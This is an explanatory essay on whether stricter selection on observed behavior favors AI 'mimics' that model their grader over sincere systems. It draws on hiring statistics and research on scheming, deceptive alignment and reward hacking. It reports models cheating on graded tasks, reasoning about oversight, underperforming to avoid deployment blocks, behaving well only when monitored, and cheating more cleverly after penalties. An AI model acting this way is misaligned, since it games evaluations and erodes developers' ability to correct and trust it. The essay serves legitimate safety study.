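# Does selecting harder on behavior produce more convincing mimics?

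## The argument and the background it needs

An employer can usually judge candidates only by their behavior in an interview, a trial task, or perhaps a trial week. Suppose two candidates remain. One wants what the firm wants, which is to make good widgets and have customers come back. The other wants the job, has worked out what the interviewer likes to hear, and says it. Both interview well, and the employer has to choose between them even though their behavior may look identical.

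Developers of AI systems are in a similar position. They train a system by scoring its behavior and adjusting it to do more of whatever scored well. A system that behaves well after this training may have the aims its developers intended, or it may have a good model of the person or program that assigns the scores. According to an argument from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, harder selection on observed behavior increasingly favors systems that model their evaluator over systems that share the evaluator's aims. If this is correct, developers have a problem, because they ordinarily respond to misbehavior by selecting harder.

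The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges behavior and decides what to select. A sincere system (or candidate) behaves as the evaluator wants because it shares the evaluator's aims. A mimic does so because it models the evaluator, without sharing those aims. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favors higher scores. These rough definitions are enough to state the argument, and the next section makes them more precise.

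### Vocabulary from hiring

Psychologists who study hiring have worked on the problem of the two candidates for decades. They say an applicant is faking when they deliberately answer a selection test in a way that makes them look better than they are. For example, an applicant who dreads repetitive work is faking if they agree that "I enjoy repetitive work." An applicant who honestly overrates their own patience is not faking, because the error isn't deliberate. The temptation to fake depends on the stakes, meaning how much a candidate gains from a higher score.

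The selection ratio is the fraction of candidates an employer accepts. A firm that hires 10 of 200 candidates has a selection ratio of 0.05. A smaller ratio means stricter selection.

Validity is the correlation between a test's scores and later job performance or conduct. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a test that is no better than drawing lots. If the relationship is linear, a validity of 0.3 means that a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant will, on average, perform 0.3 standard deviations above average on the job. Because validity covers the whole range of applicants, a test can have a respectable validity by screening out hopeless candidates and still be useless for ranking the top twenty. Validity is also hard to measure, since employers observe job performance only for the people they hired.

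### How reinforcement learning uses a score

A language model typically starts out by learning to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an automated grader scores its output. This score is called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

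A grader might run a program against a set of tests, compare an answer with a known solution, or use a second model trained to predict which responses people will like. Graders can also be people who score responses by hand.

Take a coding task on which the model makes eight attempts. Three programs pass all the tests and score 1, while the other five score 0, so the average is 0.375. In a simple version of the algorithm, each attempt changes the parameters θ by

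η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is the output, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The score is r, the baseline b is the average score, and η is a small step size. The update therefore makes a passing program more likely, with weight 0.625, and a failing one less likely, with weight 0.375. Training repeats this over an enormous number of tasks.

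The formula uses the output and its score, but not the reason the model produced that output. A correct program therefore receives the same weight as one that passes because the model guessed which cases the tests cover and handled only those. Carlsmith (2023) makes the general point in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training for ulterior reasons. He argues that this kind of training makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what objectives, if any, it creates inside the model. He compares the model to an engineer at a widget company who might want to make good widgets, or might want good performance reviews, either for their own sake or because they lead to a raise and a nicer house. The company may not be able to tell from the reviews alone which kind of engineer it has.

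### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. On the behavior the evaluator observes, mimics and sincere systems look alike.
2. At the highest scores mimics do better, because the evaluator makes errors and mimics fit those errors.
3. More optimization pressure moves selection into that range of scores.
4. Training can produce mimics in the first place.

If all four hold, then raising the pressure raises the share of mimics among the systems that training selects.

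Mimics and sincere systems might look alike because systems with different aims can behave the same way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a room in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. Training rewards a lit lamp. A system that wants light and a system that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so an observer who watches only what they do in that room can't tell them apart. Neither system is a mimic, since neither models an evaluator, so the example shows only that good conduct is compatible with more than one aim.

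A robot in the same paper comes closer to mimicry. Its goal is to reach corner B of a small grid, while training favors corner A. It will run five times, and training can alter it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. A robot that knew this would go to A throughout training, exactly as a robot whose goal was A would.

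The claim about the highest scores depends on the evaluator making mistakes. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. If the system discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by hiding the discovery than by announcing it. Modern evaluators have blind spots too. People tend to underinvest in preparing for rare disasters, so a system that made a supply chain cheaper day to day but more fragile in a crisis could earn high marks.

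The score an evaluator gives to action a is s(a) = q(a) + e(a), where q(a) is the action's true quality and e(a) is the evaluator's error about it. A sincere system picks the action with the highest q, and a mimic picks the action with the highest s. So the sincere system's choice can never score higher than the mimic's, and the two tie only if the action with the highest q also has the highest s. Cotra reaches much the same conclusion, that straightforward honesty can at most tie with gaming the evaluator, and that it ties only if training contains no situation in which the system could realize that dishonesty is advantageous.

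The algebra relies on three strong assumptions: both systems have equal ability, the mimic can predict e(a), and the effort of predicting puts the mimic at no disadvantage. Predicting e(a) is impossible if the errors are pure chance. Critics of the argument focus on the last assumption.

Mimics can score higher than sincere systems and still look like them, because the evaluator takes the difference in score for a difference in quality. An interviewer who falls for flattery, for example, thinks the flatterer was the better candidate.

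Selection pressure matters because an evaluator's errors affect some decisions more than others. An employer with 60 posts for 100 applicants will take nearly everyone competent, so a few points gained by charm change little. With one post and several near-perfect applicants, those few points may decide who is hired. Something similar could happen as training goes on. Early on, a model gains most by learning to write working code at all. Once it solves most tasks honestly, more of the remaining points may lie in tasks with faulty tests or no honest solution. But this depends on the grader. A grader that awards full marks only for proofs that a computer has checked line by line may be most reliable at the highest scores, in which case extra pressure would not help mimics.

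Job applicants arrive with their aims already formed, so nobody needs to argue that there are mimics among them. Training usually alters one system repeatedly instead of choosing among many, so a mimic has to arise through those alterations. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which information about what training rewards can enter a system. In internalization, training changes the system's own objective until it matches what is rewarded. In modeling, the system adds the information to its beliefs about the world, and its objective may stay the same. They suggest that modeling could happen first, because each training update is small, while a capable system might work out what training rewards from its tasks and surroundings.

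A mimic that plays along to serve a later goal of its own, as the robot does, also needs an objective that extends past the next update, some grasp of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of alteration will eventually go away. A mimic that simply wants high scores doesn't need such a long-range plan.

There is some direct evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on the presence of a grader. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated freely on graded work but still refused to help ordinary users with things like a terrorist plot. It dropped such refusals when a prompt announced grading and a grader was plainly visible. The experiment supports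 the claim that training can produce grader-dependent behavior, but because the researchers chose the tasks for their flaws, it doesn't show how often ordinary training does so.

### History of the argument

The worry is older than current AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is strong. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues connected the idea to machine learning and introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that performs well in training so that training won't change its objective. They called their analysis speculative and left open when strong optimization would lead to deception and when it would lead to shared aims.

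The comparison with hiring comes from *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra 2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only an interview or work trial that the child designs. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the website Cold Takes, retells the story with applicants who include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run; and schemers, who want the money and power. Sycophants and schemers are both mimics as this report uses the term. Cotra's 2022 essay named the general strategy "playing the training game", which means making behavior look as desirable as possible to the evaluators while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that raises reward.

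In 2023 Carlsmith distinguished systems that value reward for its own sake from schemers, which seek reward to gain power later. He put the chance that training would produce a schemer at about 25%, assuming ordinary training methods and a capable, goal-directed system that understands its own situation.

Recent versions draw on observations of real models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found that during part of its reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight that lay outside the task it was given. They suggest that training with a lot of computing power might favor such reasoning in general. In a 2026 lecture series, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that present training methods produce models that want high scores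 and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

### The opposing view

Harder selection on good behavior might instead remove mimics, because real mimics are imperfect and pretending takes work. Carlsmith observes that an innocent person can tell the police where they were on the night of the murder by remembering it, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. A schemer must likewise work out that good behavior serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. In Carlsmith's toy calculation, a model that can take 10,000 steps of thought per input and spends ten of them deciding to play along loses 0.1% of its computation to something other than the task. He doubts that the figure carries over to models with memory, which need not repeat the decision every time. He also wonders,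 with less confidence, whether intrinsic interest helps. If two people stacked bricks in a desert for a million years, one for the eventual pay and the other for love of stacking bricks, the second would probably be better at it.

Small performance losses like these have little effect on selection when training is lax. They matter once training is strict enough to punish slightly worse performance, so on both views selection pressure affects the outcome. The two views disagree about whether it favors mimics or sincere systems. Suppose a mimic gains g by fitting the evaluator's errors and loses c in performance because of the mimicry. Pressure then favors mimics if g exceeds c, and sincere systems if c exceeds g. An evaluator with few predictable errors makes g small, and one that sets convincing traps makes c large.

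Carlsmith adds that selection could be powerful enough to overcome one reason to expect schemers, which is that far more goals would motivate scheming than would lead a system to perform well sincerely. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every sincere one. If each training step could halve the range of goals still in play, 100 steps would cancel those odds, and large training runs have far more steps than that. This helps only if the steps select against schemers, which is disputed.

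Correcting a mimic that slips up may also fail to change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that an update after a detected lapse could instead improve the system's planning, so that it makes no more detectable mistakes. Christiano and Wiblin report that something like this already happens, with models penalized for cheating sometimes learning to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

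## What counts as a mimic, as pressure and as a share

A model that responds to penalties by cheating more cleverly has become a more skillful mimic, but the number of mimics has not changed. The claim that pressure raises the share of mimics is ambiguous until we specify what a mimic is, which kind of pressure is rising, and what the share is a share of.

### Modeling the evaluator and sharing its aims

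A mimic models the evaluator and lacks the evaluator's aims. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations. (A grader is a program and has no aims, so in training the relevant aims are those of the developers who built it.)

| | Shares the evaluator's aims | Lacks the evaluator's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Models the evaluator | An employee who studies the boss closely in order to serve the boss better | A mimic, such as an applicant who says whatever the interviewer likes to hear |
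| Doesn't model the evaluator | An engineer who loves good widgets and never thinks about performance reviews | A system with habits that happen to score well |

A mimic understands its evaluator, rejects the evaluator's aims, and uses its understanding to please the evaluator anyway. An employee who understands the boss but openly disagrees with everything the boss wants meets the first two conditions but not the third.

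The loyal employee who studies the boss is harder to tell from a mimic, because most of the time the two do the same things. They act differently when the boss rewards something other than what the boss wants. Suppose the boss wants clear reports but, without realizing it, gives better reviews to long ones, and both employees have noticed. The loyal one writes a short, clear report and perhaps mentions the problem, while the mimic adds ten pages. If a score is true quality plus the evaluator's error, both employees know about the error, but only the mimic uses it to get a higher score.

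This suggests a test. Hold fixed what a system believes the evaluator wants, change what it believes the evaluator rewards, and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a measurement on a similar idea. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that the grader favors some feature of computer code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is the gap

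R(grader favors the feature, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes it, users favor it)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with the users'. A well-meaning model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that European law favored one way of writing Python, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and changed its code accordingly.

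Inferences like this can make a system behave badly without changing its aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mentions a possible AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe through training that users want whatever earns reward. Such an AI is best described as sincere but mistaken. It would behave much like a mimic, but unlike a mimic, it might behave better if someone convinced it that users want something else.

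Whether something counts as a mimic also depends on which of the evaluator's aims one has in mind. An employee might pad the report to win a promotion because she could do the company more good from a higher post. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model with a similar motive. When monitored, it follows company rules that work against users, because it expects to help more people if it stays in service. The employee and the model are both mimics with respect to what the evaluator is checking, even if the evaluator would approve of their wider aims.

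Some applicants exaggerate a trait they really have. An accounting firm asks an applicant to rate how orderly she is from 1 to 10, and she says 9 when the honest answer is 7. If she had thought the firm wanted spontaneity, she might have said 5. Her answer depends on what she thinks the firm rewards, so she is faking. But she'll keep orderly books whether or not anyone checks them, and it would be odd to class her with an applicant whose true answer is 2. A count of fakers includes both, so it overstates the number of mimics. Evidence that employers hire many fakers therefore doesn't by itself show that they hire many people who lack the qualities they want.

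Habits are also hard to classify. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, an AI system learned to score well by circling endlessly and crashing into targets instead of finishing the race, with no understanding that it was being scored. If the designers had changed the scoring, the system would have kept circling until further training changed its behavior, whereas a mimic that learned of the change could have adapted at once. Højmark and colleagues don't count such systems as reward-seeking, but they add that the boundary isn't sharp, since a system can understand its own situation to a greater or lesser degree. People who study current models disagree about how much of the models' cheating is habit and how much is flexible pursuit of reward, as in the online discussion of *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*.

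A habit can do as much damage as mimicry, but it is easier to find because a system that doesn't represent its evaluator can't behave differently when the evaluator is looking.

### Reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Mimics differ in why they seek high scores. A terminal reward-seeker wants them for their own sake, while a schemer wants them as a means to a later goal. Carlsmith defines scheming more narrowly, requiring a plan to gain power. Under that definition, an AI that sought high scores to get its designers a raise would be gaming its training but not scheming.

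As long as a grader is watching, reward-seekers and schemers behave alike, and the gap that Højmark and colleagues measure doesn't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to truthfully offer a large reward for a harmful act. A terminal reward-seeker that cares only about its current score should accept, even if it knows developers will then retrain it. A schemer should decline, because retraining could keep it from achieving its later goal.

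Declining is limited evidence, because a sincere system would also decline. So would what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, which aims to remain the system in use and will give up reward now to do so. An influence-seeker resembles a schemer, but it normally plans only as far as the next round of selection or the end of its deployment, not decades ahead. A reward-seeker might also decline if it suspects a trick.

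Motives can also combine. Carlsmith imagines an employee who wants good performance reviews partly because praise is pleasant and partly because he needs the money. Motives can also form a patchwork, with different ones operating in different situations. A 2025 essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, considers a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges its answers. A drive to make tests pass, including faulty ones, and a drive to write things that readers like could together earn as much reward as scheming, since they produce the same behavior in training. Neither drive need involve thinking about a grader. A patchwork of this sort isn't a mimic, although it might include one in some situations. For example, a model might rely on rules of thumb in ordinary conversation but reason about graders on coding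 tasks that resemble its training. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs.

For practical purposes, Carlsmith asks whether a mixture contains enough scheming to produce the behavior that makes schemers dangerous, such as hiding misaligned goals from tests or deliberately underperforming. The amount needed may vary with the behavior, so there may be no single percentage at which a mixture becomes a schemer. According to Redwood Research, a reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would probably still take the bait in a truthful test, because the immediate reward outweighs the distant prospect of power. But the same interest could be enough to make it sabotage safety work when it is unlikely to get caught, because it would then give up little reward.

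### Three ways to raise the pressure

An employer can raise the pressure by tightening the cut-off. If a firm hires 5 of 100 applicants instead of 20, the selection ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.05, but the applicants and their answers stay the same. A stricter cut-off may leave a higher fraction of mimics among those hired, but it can't add any to the pool.

Raising the stakes can instead change how the same people answer. Suppose the firm still hires 20 of 100 but announces in advance that it has doubled the salary. Some applicants who would have answered frankly now exaggerate, though their underlying traits haven't changed. In real labor markets the two kinds of pressure tend to occur together, since a better salary also attracts more applicants and so lowers the selection ratio. Comparing well-paid and badly paid jobs therefore can't by itself separate their effects.

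Incentives can affect language models too. In one test in OpenAI's study of metagaming, a model learned that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. The researchers gave both versions to copies of the model saved at successive points in its reinforcement learning. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training, but only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. The training history was the same for both versions, so the incentive must account for the difference.

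More training steps can change a candidate's beliefs, habits or aims. Training can therefore produce a mimic where there was none, which a cut-off can't do, or turn a mimic into a sincere system.

Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how far training lets a system fall short of the highest reward it could get. Training with little slack is like working at a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, rather than one where staff only need to make some money some of the time. Longer training isn't necessarily stricter, but he thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data, though he admits he can't make the concept very precise.

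Stricter selection doesn't distinguish between systems whose different aims lead to the same behavior, as with the lamp and the button. In Carlsmith's version, a system that wants any gold scores as well as one that wants gold coins, as long as coins are the only golden things around. Developers could tell them apart by adding golden cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins. This would make the test more varied, which is different from increasing the pressure.

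AI developers often combine these forms of pressure. They train a model, check it against evaluations kept out of training, and decide whether to release it or train it differently. Training changes the model, and the release decision is a cut-off. If the model believes that its answers in an evaluation will affect whether it is released, there are stakes as well. Researchers who report that "more pressure" produced more mimics need to specify which of these they increased.

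### Three meanings of share

In hiring, share naturally means the fraction of the people selected who are mimics. If 3 of 5 new employees are mimics, the share is 60%.

The fraction of mimics among the selected models is a poor measure for a developer who trains and releases one model, because it can only be 0 or 1. Running the model in a million conversations at once doesn't help, since every copy has the same motives. The useful quantity is the probability that a training run yields a mimic. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% for schemers is a probability of this kind. It is his degree of belief about the outcome of one run, and he says it comes from his gut rather than a count of past cases.

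*The behavioral selection model* treats such predictions roughly as Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities in light of evidence. It starts with how likely each motive is apart from selection on behavior, then adjusts for how strongly selection favors that motive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of a mimic start at 1 to 9 and selection favors mimics over sincere systems by a factor of 3. The odds become 3 to 9, so the probability of a mimic rises from 10% to 25%. A sincere system is still more likely, even though selection favors mimics.

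Share can also mean how much influence evaluator-directed reasoning has inside one model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines the influence of a pattern of thought as how different the model's actions would have been without it. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. The early copy broke the promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 24% of the time if it had read the reverse. For the late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's beliefs about the grader had much more influence on this task later in training.

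A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to this weight. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model fills in a private survey about its interest in power, then has to give a copy to a safety board that can deny it upgrades. During training, the model wrote more and more about hidden oversight and what might earn reward, but its rate of misbehavior went up and down and ended close to where it began.

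The share of training runs that yield mimics can fall while the share of mimics among released models rises. A developer might carry out 100 training runs and release the ten models with the highest scores. With light training, 40 runs yield mimics, which score no better than the sincere systems, so about four of the ten released models are mimics. With much harder training, half of those 40 runs yield sincere systems instead, but the 20 remaining mimics have learned the grader's errors so well that they take eight of the top ten places.

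| | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a run yields a mimic | 40% | 20% |
| Fraction of mimics among released models | 40% | 80% |
| Choices that depend on the grader, in a typical mimic | 60% | 90% |

Heavy training would halve the share of mimics among runs examined at random but double it among released models, which are the only ones customers use.

The share of mimics can rise even as their number falls. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are mimics. A firm that hires 50 people might take on 12 of the mimics, or 24% of its new staff. If it hires only five, it might take on three, or 60%. The number matters more if every mimic steals a little from the till, but when the firm is choosing one person to run the company, the share matters more because it is the chance that this person is a mimic.

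How skillful mimics are is separate from how common they are. Suppose that 100 models include ten clumsy mimics and five careful ones, and a new test screens out all the clumsy ones. The share of mimics drops from 15% to 5 in 90, or about 6%, but the test can't catch the mimics that remain. The average mimic is now more convincing, although no individual mimic has improved. Training can also make a single mimic more skillful. Redwood Research warns that a reward-seeker trained on truthful offers of reward might learn to stop believing them. Either way, developers would see less misbehavior in their tests, just as they would if the mimics had become sincere.

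## How a stricter cut-off changes the mix of those selected

A stricter cut-off is the easiest form of selection pressure to analyze because the pool of candidates is fixed. The evaluator accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off c, so the share of mimics among those selected depends on which candidates a higher c removes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a firm, and 100 of them are mimics. At a certain cut-off, 30% of the mimics pass and 10% of the sincere candidates do. The firm ends up with 30 mimics and 90 sincere employees, so the mimics' share is 25%. More generally, let p be the share of mimics in the pool, M(c) the fraction of mimics who score above c, and S(c) the fraction of sincere candidates who do. Bayes' rule then gives

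share of mimics = p M(c) / [p M(c) + (1 − p) S(c)]

Written as odds, as in the earlier calculation for training runs, this becomes

odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [M(c) / S(c)]

The first factor depends only on the pool, so a stricter cut-off raises the share of mimics exactly when it raises M(c)/S(c), the ratio of the two pass rates.

Mimics can be more likely than sincere candidates to pass at every cut-off without their share of those hired rising as the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose the firm raises the cut-off until 12% of the mimics and 6% of the sincere candidates pass. Mimics still pass at twice the rate, but the ratio has dropped from 3 to 2, and their share of those hired has dropped from 25% to 18%. If mimics score better than sincere candidates, we should expect them to make up a larger share of the people hired than of the applicants, but stricter hiring doesn't necessarily make the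 problem worse.

A stricter cut-off raises the pass rate of mimics relative to that of sincere candidates if each score's frequency among mimics, divided by its frequency among sincere candidates, keeps rising as the score rises. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio condition. Raising the cut-off a little removes the candidates just above the old one. Under the condition, mimics are rarer among those candidates than among the ones who stay, so the share of mimics in the selected group rises.

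The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a test has three grades. Of the sincere candidates, 50% get a C, 30% a B and 20% an A. Of the mimics, 30% get a C, 10% a B and 60% an A. The likelihood ratio of mimics to sincere candidates falls from 0.6 at C to 0.33 at B, then rises to 3 at A. But the ratio of their pass rates rises with each stricter cut-off, from 1 if the firm accepts everyone to 1.4 if it requires at least a B and 3 if it requires an A.

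### A worked example

Suppose mimics are again 10% of the pool. Sincere candidates' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mimics' scores follow the same distribution but with mean 0.5, perhaps because they know what the interviewer likes. The likelihood ratio at score x is then exp(0.5x − 0.125), which rises without limit as x increases, so the condition holds.

The next example changes only the sincere candidates' standard deviation, which is now 1.2. Their average is still 0, half a point below the mimics'.

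| Cut-off | Mimics who pass | Sincere who pass, SD 1 | Share of mimics | Sincere who pass, SD 1.2 | Share of mimics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 25% | 4.8% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 34% | 0.62% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.023% | 0.003% | 45% | 0.043% | 6% |

With equal spreads, the mimics' share climbs steadily towards 100% as the cut-off rises. When sincere candidates have the wider spread, the mimics' share rises to a peak of about 14.5% at a cut-off near 1.1, then falls towards zero. Mimics are over-represented until the cut-off reaches 3 and under-represented beyond that. An employer who had tried only moderate cut-offs would have no reason to expect the reversal.

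In the equal-spread case, the share of mimics rises more slowly than the table might suggest. A cut-off of 4 accepts only about one candidate in 19,000. If a firm hired half of its applicants, mimics would make up 13% or 14% of those hired. If it hired one in 20, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 1.7, they would make up 22%. Even fairly strict hiring therefore leaves sincere candidates in a large majority.

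### Why spread beats average far from the middle

A group's chance of passing a high cut-off depends on how far its average falls below the cut-off, measured in the group's own standard deviations. At a cut-off of 4, the mimics' average is 3.5 standard deviations short. Sincere candidates are 4 short if their standard deviation is 1, but only 3.3 short if it is 1.2, which makes them more likely to pass than the mimics. The mimics' half-point head start stays the same as the cut-off rises, while the advantage of a wider spread grows in proportion to the cut-off and eventually exceeds any fixed head start.

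Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, proved that if two normal distributions have different standard deviations, the share of the upper tail that comes from the one with the larger standard deviation approaches 100% as the cut-off rises, whatever the means. If the standard deviations are equal, the same is true of the distribution with the higher mean. Small differences can be enough to give one group most of the upper tail. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have means of 100 and 101 and standard deviations of 10 and 11, and the second group makes up about four-fifths of the top 0.1%.

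A group whose scores are more spread out should be over-represented at the bottom as well as the top. Fox and Hill cite 2016 results for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in which male students were over-represented in both the highest and lowest score ranges. The same pattern offers a way to check the mimicry argument. If mimics beat sincere candidates at the top because their scores are more spread out, and the distributions are roughly symmetric, there should also be unusually many mimics among the worst performers.

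The same effect appears in contests with a single winner. March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, compared one organization with a number of identical competitors. Against a single competitor, an organization with a higher average performance always has a better than even chance of winning, whatever its spread. As the number of competitors grows, spread matters more, and in the limit the average is irrelevant. Spread therefore matters more when an evaluator chooses the best of many candidates than when it chooses the better of two, even if it uses the same test for both.

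*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that when places are few, a rule that ignores group membership picks many more candidates from the group with the higher variance. An evaluator who knew each candidate's group could correct for this by setting a higher threshold for the high-variance group, so that the same fraction of each group is accepted. This correction isn't available against mimics, because an evaluator who could already tell mimics from sincere people wouldn't need the test.

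### Other shapes of tail

The takeover depends on the bell curve's tails, which thin out very quickly. The tails of a Laplace distribution fall more slowly. Far from the middle, each extra point on the cut-off divides the pass rate by the same factor, so a fixed lead gives a fixed advantage. If both types in the example had Laplace scores with a scale of 1, and mimics kept their half-point lead, mimics' share of those selected would reach about 15% at a cut-off of 0.5 and stay there at any higher cut-off.

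With even longer tails, the mimics' head start eventually stops mattering. If both types had Cauchy distributions with a scale of 1, the mimics' share would rise from 10% to a peak of just under 14%, fall to 11% at a cut-off of 4, and continue falling towards 10%. A candidate who clears an extremely high cut-off on a Cauchy distribution has probably cleared it by a wide margin, so the half-point head start would have made no difference.

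Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, worked out when this happens. In their model, half of all firms have high skill, which adds one point to performance. The rest of each firm's performance is luck, drawn once and then fixed. In a simulation with 50 firms, they repeatedly replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms. When luck was normally distributed, firms that had survived longer were more likely to have high skill. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, the proportion with high skill rose at first and then fell back close to one half.

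They also proved a general result that depends on the hazard rate, the rate at which candidates who have passed the current bar drop out as the bar rises slightly. If the hazard rate of the luck distribution increases with the score, as it does for the normal distribution, tighter selection always raises the share of the type with the fixed advantage. If the hazard rate eventually decreases, as it does for the log-normal distribution often used to model incomes, that share eventually falls.

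Denrell and colleagues worried that selection would miss the skilled firms. If mimics have the fixed advantage instead, the result is partly reassuring, because long tails stop the evaluator from selecting almost only mimics. But long tails would also stop selection from favoring sincere candidates if they had the advantage. At extreme cut-offs, the score would no longer help the evaluator tell mimics from sincere candidates.

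### Scores with a ceiling

Many tests have a maximum score. Suppose all 1,000 applicants get full marks. Then no cut-off below full marks removes anyone, and mimics remain 10% of those who pass. If the firm has only 20 places and draws lots, it will hire two mimics on average. It could instead break the tie by another measure, such as who finished fastest, but this would be a new test, and one type might well do better on it.

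More often, only some candidates reach the ceiling. If 60% of the mimics and 30% of the sincere candidates get full marks, mimics make up 18% of those selected when the firm requires full marks, the strictest cut-off possible. A ceiling therefore limits how far a stricter cut-off can raise or lower the share of mimics.

Similarly, in the simple reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, a task on which every attempt earns full marks stops changing the model, because no attempt scores above or below the average. Reward-seekers and schemers could tie in this way because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, all motives perfectly fitted to a training process lead to the same behavior in training. Sincere systems would also tie with them if the grader rewarded only what its designers wanted.

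However, training can change a model's motives even when different motives would earn the same score. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever motive was already dominant, even though always complying would have earned the same reward as complying only when watched. Before a model reaches the maximum reward, updates strengthen whatever produced its successful attempts, which doesn't happen when a cut-off is applied to a fixed pool.

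### Which type has the longer tail

Whether mimics or sincere systems make up most of those selected at high cut-offs depends on how their scores are distributed, which the argument so far leaves open. There is some reason to expect mimics to have the longer upper tail. A mimic gains by fitting the evaluator's errors, and some mimics will presumably do this much better than others, which increases the spread of their scores as well as the average. In the example with equal spreads, suppose the half-point advantage is only an average, and individual gains vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the gains are normally distributed and unrelated to ability, the standard deviation of the mimics' scores rises from 1 to about 1.12, and their share of the systems selected at a cut-off of 4 rises from 45% to about 75%.

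Mimicry could even help candidates pass a high cut-off without raising their average score. Suppose mimics misjudge the interviewer as often as they read her correctly, so their average gain is zero but the variation is the same. They would still make up about 38% of the candidates above a cut-off of 4, because the ones who guessed badly would score below it.

But knowledge of the evaluator could also narrow the spread of mimics' scores. March argues that learning often makes performance more reliable, as people standardize their work and master known techniques. If this removes exceptionally good results as well as bad ones, a well-informed competitor can do better on average but be less likely to come first. A mimic who gives the interviewer the approved answer to every question may reliably get a good score but seldom a brilliant one. Sincere candidates, who don't tailor their answers,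 could vary more, with some putting the interviewer off and others impressing her more than any rehearsed answer would.

Sincere systems also don't have to spend effort pretending, which raises their average score relative to mimics, although *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that schemers could reduce this effort by relying on quick rules of thumb. Someone who cares about the work may also practice when nobody is watching, which would improve their score when they are evaluated. But they may also put effort into things the evaluator doesn't measure. An engineer who spends a week making a widget safer in a way no inspector will notice has a week less to spend on improving her score.

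Recent tests of AI models suggest that evaluators' errors can account for a large part of the highest scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of programming tasks, according to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

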